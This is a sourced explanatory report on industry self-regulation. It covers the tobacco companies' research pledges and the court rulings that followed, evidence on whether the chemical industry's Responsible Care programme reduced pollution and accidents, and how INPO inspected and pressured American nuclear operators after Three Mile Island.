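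The companies kept the promise that was easiest to check, to set up a research committee. Journalists would have noticed within weeks if none had appeared. Outsiders could also have checked the promise of a disinterested advisory board, but the companies kept that one poorly, since they chose the members and their Committee gave some of them grants. Little's promise to publish bad news was harder to check because nobody outside Reynolds could see its unpublished data. Publishing that data would have threatened sales of the company's main product, and until courts obtained the files, Reynolds ran little risk of being caught withholding it.

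### When the companies conceded that smoking causes cancer

In October 1999, 45 years after the Frank Statement and 35 years after the Surgeon General's report, Philip Morris announced on its website that there was an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer. Even then, the company had not clearly accepted the consensus. When a shareholder described the page as an admission that cigarettes cause illness, Philip Morris denied this in a letter sent on its behalf to the financial regulator in February 2000.

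By 2005, Philip Morris USA's website stated that the company agreed with the consensus. Lorillard accepted that smoking can cause lung cancer and other serious diseases. Reynolds conceded that smoking causes disease in some individuals "in combination with other factors".

The companies' earlier denials probably don't explain everything smokers believed. In January 1954, 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and 92% did in 1999, so most people changed their minds without the industry's help. In research that Reynolds sponsored in 1970, however, 68% of smokers either agreed that smoking in moderation was safe or said they didn't know, which is evidence against the companies' argument in court that the public had never believed them.

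### The industry's defence

The companies argued that they had kept their research pledge in full. They pointed to 1,335 grants to nearly 1,200 scientists, who produced at least 6,400 publications, mostly in peer-reviewed journals. Grantees could publish whatever they found, and some reported links between smoking and disease. The Surgeon General's reports and a 1996 Food and Drug Administration document cited Council-funded work hundreds of times. Allan Brandt, the government's historian, agreed at the trial that the Council and the companies together had eventually covered all areas of research on smoking and disease, though with different emphases.

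This is good evidence that the grantees did real science, but weaker evidence that the Council wanted to know whether cigarettes were killing people. An industry risks little by letting scientists publish freely if most of them are studying something else. Most Council grantees believed that smoking caused serious and often fatal diseases, yet in four decades the Council never acknowledged that anyone had proved it.

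The government alleged that the industry also cut off research that became threatening. One example was a set of experiments in which a contractor, Microbiological Associates, exposed mice to cigarette smoke. In January 1979 a Philip Morris scientist, Thomas Osdene, complained that the work's "main mission seems to be to prove that smoking causes cancer". The following year the advisory board declined to fund a third long-term study. The companies have a fair answer here. The first study had produced no lung cancers, and the project's director agreed that the board could reasonably expect a third to fail too. The Council also paid for the second study to finish and for the time the scientists spent writing a 1986 article, which reported that smoke was weakly carcinogenic in mouse lungs. Still, Osdene's complaint suggests that one senior company scientist did not think the programme was meant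 to prove that smoking causes cancer.

The companies' other main argument was that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer. For the first decade they were partly right. Lewis Robbins, the head of cancer control at the US Public Health Service, concluded in 1961 that there was "no proof" of causation, and several section heads at the National Cancer Institute wanted experimental evidence before they would accept it. Kessler also found that scientists had reached no consensus before 1964. But the scientific dispute does not excuse the companies' public denials, because she found that they denied any link while their own documents recognised one.

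Some of the signatories may have been sincere at first. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, recalled that many officials in 1953 thought the charges against smoking would eventually prove false. To them, research looked like an easy way to clear the product's name. Keeping the pledge threatened the companies' profits only as the evidence against smoking grew, and nothing in it required them to act on unfavorable findings.

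The companies' defence is much weaker for the years after 1964. Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants accepted that the Surgeon General's conclusions then became the scientific consensus, but argued that disagreeing with a consensus is not fraud. They also argued that the government had identified no statements after 1984 in which they volunteered their views on causation to the public. Yet Reynolds bought newspaper and magazine advertisements in 1985 to argue that the controversy over smoking and health "remains an open one". In 1990 it wrote to an elementary school principal that scientists did not know what caused the diseases associated with smoking, and encouraged him to share this with his pupils.

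### What finally bound the companies

The Frank Statement gave smokers little to enforce. A federal court ruled in 1999 that a company does not take on a special legal duty to the public by acknowledging a responsibility in an advertisement. Plaintiffs needed other grounds, such as fraud, to hold the companies liable for what they had told the public.

Individual smokers had limited success. Plaintiffs won 31 of the 75 cases that reached a verdict between 1995 and 2005, but only seven had collected any money once appeals were over, a total of $115 million. State governments had more leverage. In 1998 the companies and state attorneys general signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which dissolved both the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute. It also prohibited the manufacturers from:

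- misrepresenting the health effects of tobacco
- agreeing with one another to suppress research or information about health hazards
- marketing to young people
- setting up a new joint research body like the Council.

Unlike the promises of 1954, the settlement's obligations were specific, and state courts could enforce them. The companies argued that the settlement made further federal action unnecessary, but Kessler ruled in 2004 that the settlement alone did not remove the risk of future fraud.

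The federal government had filed its own suit in September 1999. The Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that Judge Kessler dismissed the government's claims for medical costs but let the suit proceed under RICO, a racketeering law best known for its use against organised crime. Shortly before the trial, she found that eleven senior people at Philip Morris had violated an order to preserve documents. She barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million.

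The final judgment, in August 2006, cost the companies far less than the government wanted. An appeals court had ruled in 2005 that RICO remedies must prevent future violations, so the government could not make the companies surrender past profits. The government then asked for $130 billion for a programme to help smokers quit, and later reduced its demands to $14.5 billion, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. Kessler concluded that the appeals ruling barred her from ordering such payments.

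She instead prohibited further fraud and the use of terms such as "light" and "low tar". Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* lists two other orders that let outsiders see more of what the companies were doing: to keep their internal litigation documents public for 15 years, and to give the government detailed marketing data for ten. The companies also had to publish corrective statements about the harm from smoking and second-hand smoke, the addictiveness of nicotine, the lack of benefit from low-tar cigarettes, and their design of cigarettes to optimise nicotine delivery.

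In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld most of the judgment but dismissed the case against the two defunct trade bodies (D.C. Circuit, 2009). The Supreme Court declined to hear further appeals in 2010. The companies then spent years contesting the wording of the corrective statements. In 2015 the appeals court ruled that Kessler could not make them say they had deliberately deceived the public, because this would address past conduct rather than prevent future fraud (Justia, *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, 2015). In 2017 the court objected to another phrase, about low-tar cigarettes, on similar grounds.

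The first statements appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, more than eleven years after the judgment and nearly 64 years after the Frank Statement. The newspaper campaign ended in May 2018 and the television campaign that November, according to *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements*. The companies added the statements to their websites from June 2018 and to cigarette packs from November 2018. In 2020 they were still contesting the requirement to post signs in shops. In August 2022 the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation's *Sixteen Year Anniversary of Final Ruling in U.S. vs Philip Morris USA* listed those signs as "coming soon".

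## Did the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduce pollution and accidents?

Researchers have found no good evidence that Responsible Care reduced pollution, but some evidence that it reduced accidents. The chemical industry created the programme in response to leaks at two Union Carbide plants. On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from the plant in Bhopal, India, killing between 3,000 and 10,000 people, according to Barnett and King. Another leak followed at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. Researchers have been able to study the programme closely because American plants must report their toxic emissions and serious accidents.

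### How the programme worked

The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association created Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. Its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the idea in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The American association, which became the American Chemistry Council in 2000, had about 180 members, who made most of the industry's output.

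Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which consisted of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered community relations and emergencies, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

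Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. At first companies had no deadline for putting the practices in place, and Nash reports that only a consultant who tabulated the results knew how any one company was doing. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its stated policy was to revoke the membership of companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none.

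Oversight became somewhat stricter in the 1990s. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice, and decided to let a board committee know which companies were lagging. Board members and staff urged those companies to do more, and some of the companies reportedly gave up their membership. In 2000 the board decided to rank members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them.

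Members could also volunteer for a review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. About half had done so by July 2000. The team checked, for example, whether a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the team's report and decided who saw it.

### What changed inside the companies

Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 mid-sized members whose responses to Responsible Care varied a great deal. Some companies said the programme had changed little beyond their paperwork, while at others senior managers had taken charge of it and committed substantial resources.

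Almost all of the 16 companies had increased their work with local communities, and many interviewees thought this was the programme's whole purpose. All 16 also demanded more of the distributors that stored and delivered their chemicals. They audited their carriers' safety practices, and a few had stopped using distributors that fell short.

The distributors therefore had a commercial reason to take safety codes seriously. They were also tired of undergoing a different audit for each manufacturer, so their association set up a single scheme with outside auditors. In 1995 the association expelled three companies for refusing to submit their policies for checking, and it later expelled nine more for refusing on-site audits. Chemical manufacturers could put pressure on a careless distributor by taking their business elsewhere, but they had no comparable leverage over a careless competitor.

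### Who joined, and whether they cut pollution faster

King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry using the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of emissions. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, so their data included three years before the programme began. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants.

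The inventory includes both phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon, and food colouring, so the total weight released is a poor measure of harm. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by the size of spill that companies must report under federal law. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, because those are the reporting thresholds for the two chemicals. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit in that year, and scored each plant as dirty if it emitted more and clean if it emitted less.

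Large firms, firms that specialised in chemicals and firms with well-known names were more likely to be members, and these firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Firms that polluted heavily for their size and branch were also more likely to be members, as were firms in the dirtier branches, which fits adverse selection. But King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

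Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all lasting differences between firms. They could then estimate the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. They were therefore cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that it did not speed improvement up.

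The industry's overall toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, and progress was faster after 1990 than before. But the acceleration came from non-members, while members continued to improve at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing the attention of activists and others to companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would have made members look dirtier than they were.

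An average can hide good work by individual companies. Lenox told his university's student newspaper that some major members, such as DuPont, had made real efforts to cut emissions, but many others were doing almost nothing (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)).

### Did joining make plants dirtier?

Firms that already polluted heavily may have joined the programme, or firms may have let their standards slip after joining. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate these two explanations using instrumental variables, which influence whether a firm joins but should not affect its pollution in any other way. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001.

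Their main idea depends on the fact that a firm joins as a whole but pollutes plant by plant. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical coming under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey:

1. Dow has to pay for the clean-up anyway, so promising to reduce pollution costs it less, and it becomes more likely to join Responsible Care.
2. If it joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana.
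3. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change what the Louisiana plant emits.
4. If plants like the one in Louisiana then pollute more or less than similar plants whose owners faced no such pressure elsewhere, membership is the likely cause.

One measure of pressure was the share of pollution from a firm's other plants that fell under a federal rule on hazardous air pollutants. The rule required plants to match the controls used by the best performers in their category.

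A firm with only one plant has no other plants to use in this way, so for the full sample Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used two different instruments: whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and how common membership was in its branch of the industry. A firm that had joined the association years earlier for its lobbying would have entered the programme more or less by default.

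In one study, membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by an average of 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of reductions. Pollution intensity, or pollution relative to the size of the plant's operations, was 15.1% higher.

The estimate is reliable only if the instruments are valid. If Dow, for example, learned something in New Jersey and used it to clean up Louisiana too, the method would wrongly attribute that improvement to membership, and the programme's true effect would be worse than the estimate. The error would run the other way if Dow moved its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana, because the extra pollution would be wrongly attributed to membership. Firms that belonged to the association before 1989 may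 also have differed from other firms in lasting ways, such as having older plants.

The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, found an increase in pollution in only some versions of the model, and no average reduction in any. The evidence that the programme failed to cut pollution therefore seems stronger than the evidence that it raised it.

The raw figures are more favourable to the industry. In the draft's sample, members' toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% for non-members. But members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty firms tended to improve faster than clean ones anyway, so the gap is weak evidence that the programme worked.

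### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The same two economists found a much better result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, which companies must report to the federal workplace safety agency.

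The instrumental variable was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Firms with a high share had to install pollution controls anyway, so joining the programme cost them less. Equipment that burns or absorbs gases before they leave a plant does little to prevent explosions or falls, so a high share should not have affected accidents directly.

A simple comparison makes members look worse, as the figures in the economists' presentation, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show:

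| | Accidents per 100 plants per year |
|---|---|
| Non-members' plants, recorded | 1.12 |
| Members' plants, recorded | 1.59 |
| Members' plants, as the model predicts them | 1.32 |
| Members' plants, as the model predicts them without the programme | 4.31 |

The estimated effect, the difference between the last two rows, is a reduction of 2.99 accidents per 100 plants, or 69.3%. The model implies that members' plants were inherently far more dangerous than others and that the programme removed most of the extra danger.

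An effect this large is hard to believe, because it implies that without the programme, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. For accidents that involved process safety or breaches of standards related to the programme's codes, the study predicted 6.70 per 100 plants without the programme. These are a subset of all accidents, so they cannot outnumber the 4.31 accidents of every kind. The main estimates were also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

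When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The recorded rate was 1.59, which implies a rate of about 2.25 without the programme and therefore a cut of nearly 30%. That is more plausible and still worthwhile. They valued the avoided losses at $180 million a year. Both methods suggest that the programme reduced accidents.

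The economists think the two outcomes differ because improving safety cost less and was more profitable. A plant can become safer if senior managers focus more on safety, and the programme gave them reasons to do so. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, and chief executives from leading firms pressed laggards at regional meetings. Workers also want to avoid injury, which gives them their own reason to follow safety instructions. Fewer accidents reduce a company's insurance and liability costs.

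Cutting pollution, by contrast, often requires a company to redesign its process or buy new equipment. Some of the chemicals in the inventory had no legal emission limits, so a company might gain nothing by reducing them. Publicity may also have mattered, because a fatal explosion is likely to make the news, while an outsider has to consult a federal database to learn that a plant's routine emissions have not fallen.

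If this explanation is right, Responsible Care worked where members' own interests already favoured improvement and they mainly needed prompting, but did little where keeping the pledge would have cost them money. The presidential commission on the 2010 BP oil spill recommended that offshore drillers set up a self-regulation programme modelled on Responsible Care, although according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, nobody had yet shown that Responsible Care reduced accidents.

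### What the programme did for share prices

Companies created Responsible Care partly to stop one firm's accident from damaging all the others, and it seems to have achieved that aim. Barnett and King examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that caused injuries or deaths. For each, they tracked how the shares of other firms with chemical operations moved over five days and compared this with the shares' usual movement relative to the market. The sample covered 735 firms.

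Before Bhopal, an accident reduced the value of other firms in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3% on average. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the programme began. Barnett and King found that the time elapsed since Bhopal did not explain the change, which suggests that it did not happen because investors had forgotten the disaster.

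The programme protected firms by reducing the reaction to accidents at members' plants. Non-members benefited as much as members did, without paying for the programme. Lenox reports that non-members tended to be small or to make few chemicals, so their absence probably did not trouble the public much.

Barnett and King think the programme calmed people mainly by giving them information. Members ran thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. It also improved its emergency centre, which put rescue workers in touch with experts on the chemicals involved. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he was no longer afraid, because the company had been open about its precautions.

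Share prices reflect what investors expected, and Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated. Still, their result helps explain how the programme could survive for a decade without reducing pollution. Its members wanted to protect the industry's reputation, and they could do that by reassuring people. Succeeding at this may even have weakened their reasons to police one another, since a competitor's accident now cost them less.

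### Outside auditors from 2005

Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that the chemical industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings but then reacted constructively. It changed the programme's leadership, introduced outside verification and designed a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short.

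The industry had other reasons for reform. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988, according to a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Membership therefore became less informative about a company, and some members had begun to distance themselves from the programme.

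The association announced the new rules in 2002 and launched them in 2005. Every member had to adopt a formal management system for safety, health, security and the environment, and pass audits of its headquarters and a sample of its plants by the end of 2007. The auditors had to be independent and accredited, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. A company could combine the audit with one for the ISO 14001 environmental standard. The association also required members to disclose environmental data on its website. These were still the programme's main requirements when Vidovic and colleagues described it in 2013. By then, chemical associations in about 60 countries had their own versions.

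Many critics had blamed the programme's poor record on self-reporting, so the introduction of audited certification in 2005 was a good test of whether auditors would help. In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions from members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average.

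The 2013 draft, which used data from 935 plants, shows how the choice of measure could make the programme look more effective. In a simple comparison, the gap between members' and non-members' emissions narrowed by about 58,000 pounds per plant after certification, but in percentage terms members' emissions fell no faster than non-members'. The draft did find some signs of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, so the audits may have needed more time to take effect.

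Li, Khanna and Vidovic ran a similar test for safety in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. They followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents either. This is compatible with the earlier finding that Responsible Care reduced accidents, because that study compared members with non-members, while this one tested whether certification improved on what members were already doing.

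Companies may have begun preparing when the association announced the audits in 2002, and a comparison around 2005 would miss any early benefit. A more basic problem is that the auditors certified management systems. A company had to show that it set goals and tracked its progress, but the programme still did not require it to cut pollution by any particular amount.

ISO 14001 has the same limitation, but Prakash and Potoski found that companies certified under it polluted less, possibly because most of them chose to be audited or had a large customer that insisted on it. Members of the chemical association, by contrast, had to accept audits to remain members, and many had joined for the association's lobbying.

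## Why did nuclear operators submit to inspection by their own institute, INPO?

American nuclear operators let the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspect their plants because they thought another serious accident, at any company's plant, could end nuclear power in the United States. They also had more to lose by refusing than chemical companies had under Responsible Care. A utility that left INPO risked losing its insurance, and a federal regulator could close a plant that failed to correct its problems.

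### From Three Mile Island to INPO

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators didn't recognise the problem, and part of the reactor core melted. The accident cost billions of dollars in plant losses, clean-up and litigation.

Eighteen months earlier, much the same failure had occurred at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The shift supervisor worked out what was happening and prevented any damage, but nobody passed the lesson on to other plants, according to Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed history of INPO, reports that officials remembered each utility at the time as an "island unto itself".

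President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. In autumn 1979 the commission called for strict government standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities were already planning to do this. In a speech as the report came out, John Selby, the head of a Michigan utility, said nuclear power was "on trial, probably for its life" (Selby, in *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*). He said that an industry committee had recommended an institute to improve plant operation, and that executives from two utilities were setting it up.

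INPO opened in December 1979. James Ellis, who later ran it, credits Bill Lee of Duke Power with leading the industry and says that utilities faced an ultimatum to join (Ellis 2015, in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*). By the end of 1980, every American utility operating or building a nuclear plant had joined.

### How INPO inspects and rates a plant

The most detailed public description of INPO's methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which studied INPO as a model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO evaluated each site every two years:

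1. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks analysing data from the plant. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are employees of other utilities who join for that one inspection.
2. The team spends two weeks at the plant. It watches operators handle simulated emergencies, examines maintenance and engineering, and looks at how managers find and correct mistakes.
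3. The inspectors take another week or two to write their report and review it with INPO's president.
4. INPO gives the plant a rating from 1 (best) to 5. The plant replies in writing with the actions it will take, and INPO follows up with weak plants and arranges help from other utilities.

INPO wants plants to aim for excellence rather than minimum compliance, so its inspectors don't use a checklist. Utilities help write the criteria and know them in advance, which is why Ellis compares an evaluation to an "open book quiz".

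At a conference each year, usually in November, INPO's president meets the chief executives in a private room, without their staff, and reveals the rating of every site. An executive whose plant has received a 4 must explain it at the meeting. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. At a larger dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former executive compared to an Academy Award.

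Attendance at the ratings meeting is compulsory. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told a reporter in 2010 that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about some of its coal plants. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said (Claims Journal).

INPO also reviews each utility's training programmes every two years and decides whether to accredit them. According to Ellis, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on this accreditation instead of doing the work itself. Training expanded after the accident, and the number of full-scale control room simulators at American utilities rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 by 1988.

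INPO shows a plant's results only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers, apart from the ratings it reveals at the conference. It shares useful lessons with other plants through a private website, without naming the site. But INPO meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and alerts it to serious problems at particular plants. If a utility's managers don't respond to INPO, it can take its complaint to the company's board of directors.

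Plants with the best INPO ratings also pay lower insurance premiums. Plant owners insure their property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by the utilities it insures. NEIL's staff can read the ratings at INPO's office but can't take copies. No utility had tried to leave INPO. One that did would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and the National Commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing its cover.

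INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million in 2010. Utilities funded it in proportion to the number of reactors they owned. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

### Why one plant's accident threatened all the others

Nuclear operators' reputations were unusually closely tied together. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, says in the presentation *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that after Three Mile Island, utilities cancelled about 100 planned reactors and the NRC issued no licence for a new one for 32 years. The accident probably doesn't explain every cancellation, since the industry had also built more capacity than customers then needed. Still, companies with no connection to Three Mile Island had good reason to think that a second accident would close their plants too.

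The NRC was the most direct threat because no utility could run a reactor without its permission. After one company's mistakes led to the accident, the NRC adopted a plan for the whole industry. It required utilities to redesign control rooms, train operators more thoroughly, report unusual events in more detail and accept more inspections.

Utilities also shared the cost of accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability. Dubin and Rothwell explain in *Preparing for the Improbable* that private insurance covers harm to the public first, and if that runs out, every reactor owner makes an equal payment. Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and thinks it was the main reason for INPO, but that seems to overstate its role. Dubin and Rothwell note that Three Mile Island showed that an accident could cost the plant's owner more than it cost the public, and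 NEIL covered the owners' losses. In his 1979 speech, Selby treated insurance as one of several concerns and put more emphasis on public confidence.

Equal payments give utilities a reason to worry about one another's safety, but a careless owner pays no more than a careful one. Dubin and Rothwell calculated that premiums based on each reactor's risk would make plants safer. NEIL's premiums are closer to this because they depend partly on INPO's ratings. Antitrust law makes it risky for an industry body to punish its members, but INPO had less need to do so because NEIL can charge risky customers more and the NRC can close an unsafe plant.

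Other features of the industry made cooperation easier. Ellis points out that most utilities served separate regions and so competed very little, and that they used nearly identical technology and had few trade secrets to protect. Most also sold electricity at regulated prices that reflected their costs, so they could expect customers to pay for much of the improvement.

Nuclear operators seem to have kept cooperating when competition increased. In 2006 Entergy's River Bend plant in Louisiana had to reduce power and shut down repeatedly because of problems that could affect its fuel. An expert from Exelon, a competitor, spent a week there advising the staff with his managers' approval, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

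### Early resistance and the Peach Bottom case

INPO's members did not always obey it. Wallace says some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until senior executives carried out a review, gave it more authority and demanded more accountability from members. Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted for longer.

The case is unusually well documented because INPO's president, Zack Pate, described it in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the utility's board. Austin, a senior executive at the utility, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988), and the NRC later released it under freedom of information law.

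INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive that managers were unwilling to confront poor work. It returned a year later, earlier than usual, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating. Pate wrote that standards there were "unacceptably low". The utility's managers were so defensive at the meeting about the results that he sent the chief executive a special letter about their behavior. He also met the chief executive privately in April 1986, after operators mishandled the control rods that regulate the reactor. The NRC was worried too, and its chairman met the chief executive that November.

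By the autumn of 1986, INPO thought the plant had improved slightly and raised its rating to 4. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. In the company's internal interviews, people described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and said operators played video games and had rubber-band fights.

The National Commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown of Peach Bottom, but Pate's letter gives a different account. In late 1986 the utility had hired six engineers from General Electric to help make its operators more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they had seen, and when that achieved nothing, they told the NRC. INPO had correctly identified the plant's culture more than two years earlier, but the plant ran for almost 15 months after learning that it had received the lowest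 possible rating.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. At the utility's request, INPO assembled a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The panel objected that senior managers were blaming the operators and accepting no responsibility themselves. INPO inspected again in September 1987 and gave the plant another rating of 5. When its team presented further findings in October, the chief executive asked why it was telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

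Pate then wrote to the board that operators had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held to account, and that moving the same managers into new positions would change little. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC. In his covering letter, Austin wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility and was looking outside the company for someone to lead its nuclear operations. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

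The National Commission treats this as when the industry learned that INPO had real power. That is fair, but INPO had spent more than two years warning the utility in private, and it was the NRC's order that stopped the plant. The utility's chief executive could ignore a bad rating while his reactors were earning money, but this became much harder when he needed the regulator's permission to restart them. INPO did sometimes succeed without an order. During its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had dealt with particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

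### Did plants become safer?

The industry's own figures show a great improvement. Wallace compares a typical plant in the 1980s with one about 30 years after INPO's founding:

| | 1980s | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic shutdowns per year | 7 | 0 |
| Radiation exposure | Within legal limits | One-sixth of the 1980s level |

The capacity factor is the electricity a plant generates as a share of what it could generate by running at full power all year. Ellis put it at 92% in 2015. It mainly measures productivity, and a plant could raise it by postponing repairs.

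Automatic shutdowns are a better indicator of safety. When instruments detect a malfunction, control rods drop into the reactor core within seconds to stop the nuclear reaction. A shutdown at high power puts great stress on equipment, which can cause further failures. Each shutdown is also another chance for the safety system to fail, and operators who see many of them may stop following emergency procedures carefully.

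Simple counts of shutdowns can mislead, however, because a plant already closed for repairs can't shut down again. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, therefore studied 5,349 periods of continuous operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991. They estimated the risk that a running reactor would have an unplanned outage, allowing for the time since its last refuelling and the length of its previous stoppage. More than 70% of unplanned outages began with a rapid shutdown.

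Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91. The fall was statistically significant at 27 plants, and no plant had a significant increase. Plants that started with a high risk improved most, as INPO wanted, although bad luck in the first period may explain the high starting risk at some of them. Neither of the two Peach Bottom reactors had a significant fall over the whole period.

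### How much of the improvement was due to INPO?

Nobody has measured INPO's effect separately. Every utility had joined by the end of 1980, so researchers could not compare American members with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care. The NRC was also imposing its new rules in the same years, and David and colleagues describe the safety effort as led by the NRC.

The timing is also inconclusive. Most of the fall in outages came after 1985, which fits Wallace's account of INPO gaining authority after its first five years. But in the late 1980s the NRC also began closing plants it considered unsafe, some for years. Operators were gaining experience as well, and would probably have improved somewhat without any inspectors. Some of the rise in capacity factors had nothing to do with safety. Devanney attributes much of the 1980s increase to demand catching up with an industry that had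 overbuilt.

The effect of electricity-market reform is easier to isolate. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. Safety at the sold reactors was no worse and possibly better, although critics had expected the new owners to skimp on it. The measures were malfunctions that forced a change in power, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. The sold reactors also generated considerably more electricity.

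Hausman thinks the new owners improved maintenance and management because a safety problem that stopped a reactor now cost them a lot in lost sales. Price-regulated utilities had less reason to care. INPO and the NRC oversaw both groups, so their oversight can't explain the difference. But market reform came too late to have caused the fall in outages by 1991.

Her estimates are imprecise because accidents of any kind are rare, and the estimates can't directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. She also warns that the result probably depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. Without one, an owner might save money by keeping a reactor running when it needs repairs.

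Rees's explanation is more sociological. He calls INPO's approach "communitarian regulation" and emphasises communal pressure, professional training and a shared industrial morality. He argues that utilities came to see themselves as hostages of one another and organised to protect themselves from the worst operators among them. This theory would predict the ratings meeting and the week of free help at River Bend. Peach Bottom shows the theory's limits, because years of disapproval from other nuclear professionals did not persuade the utility's leaders to change.

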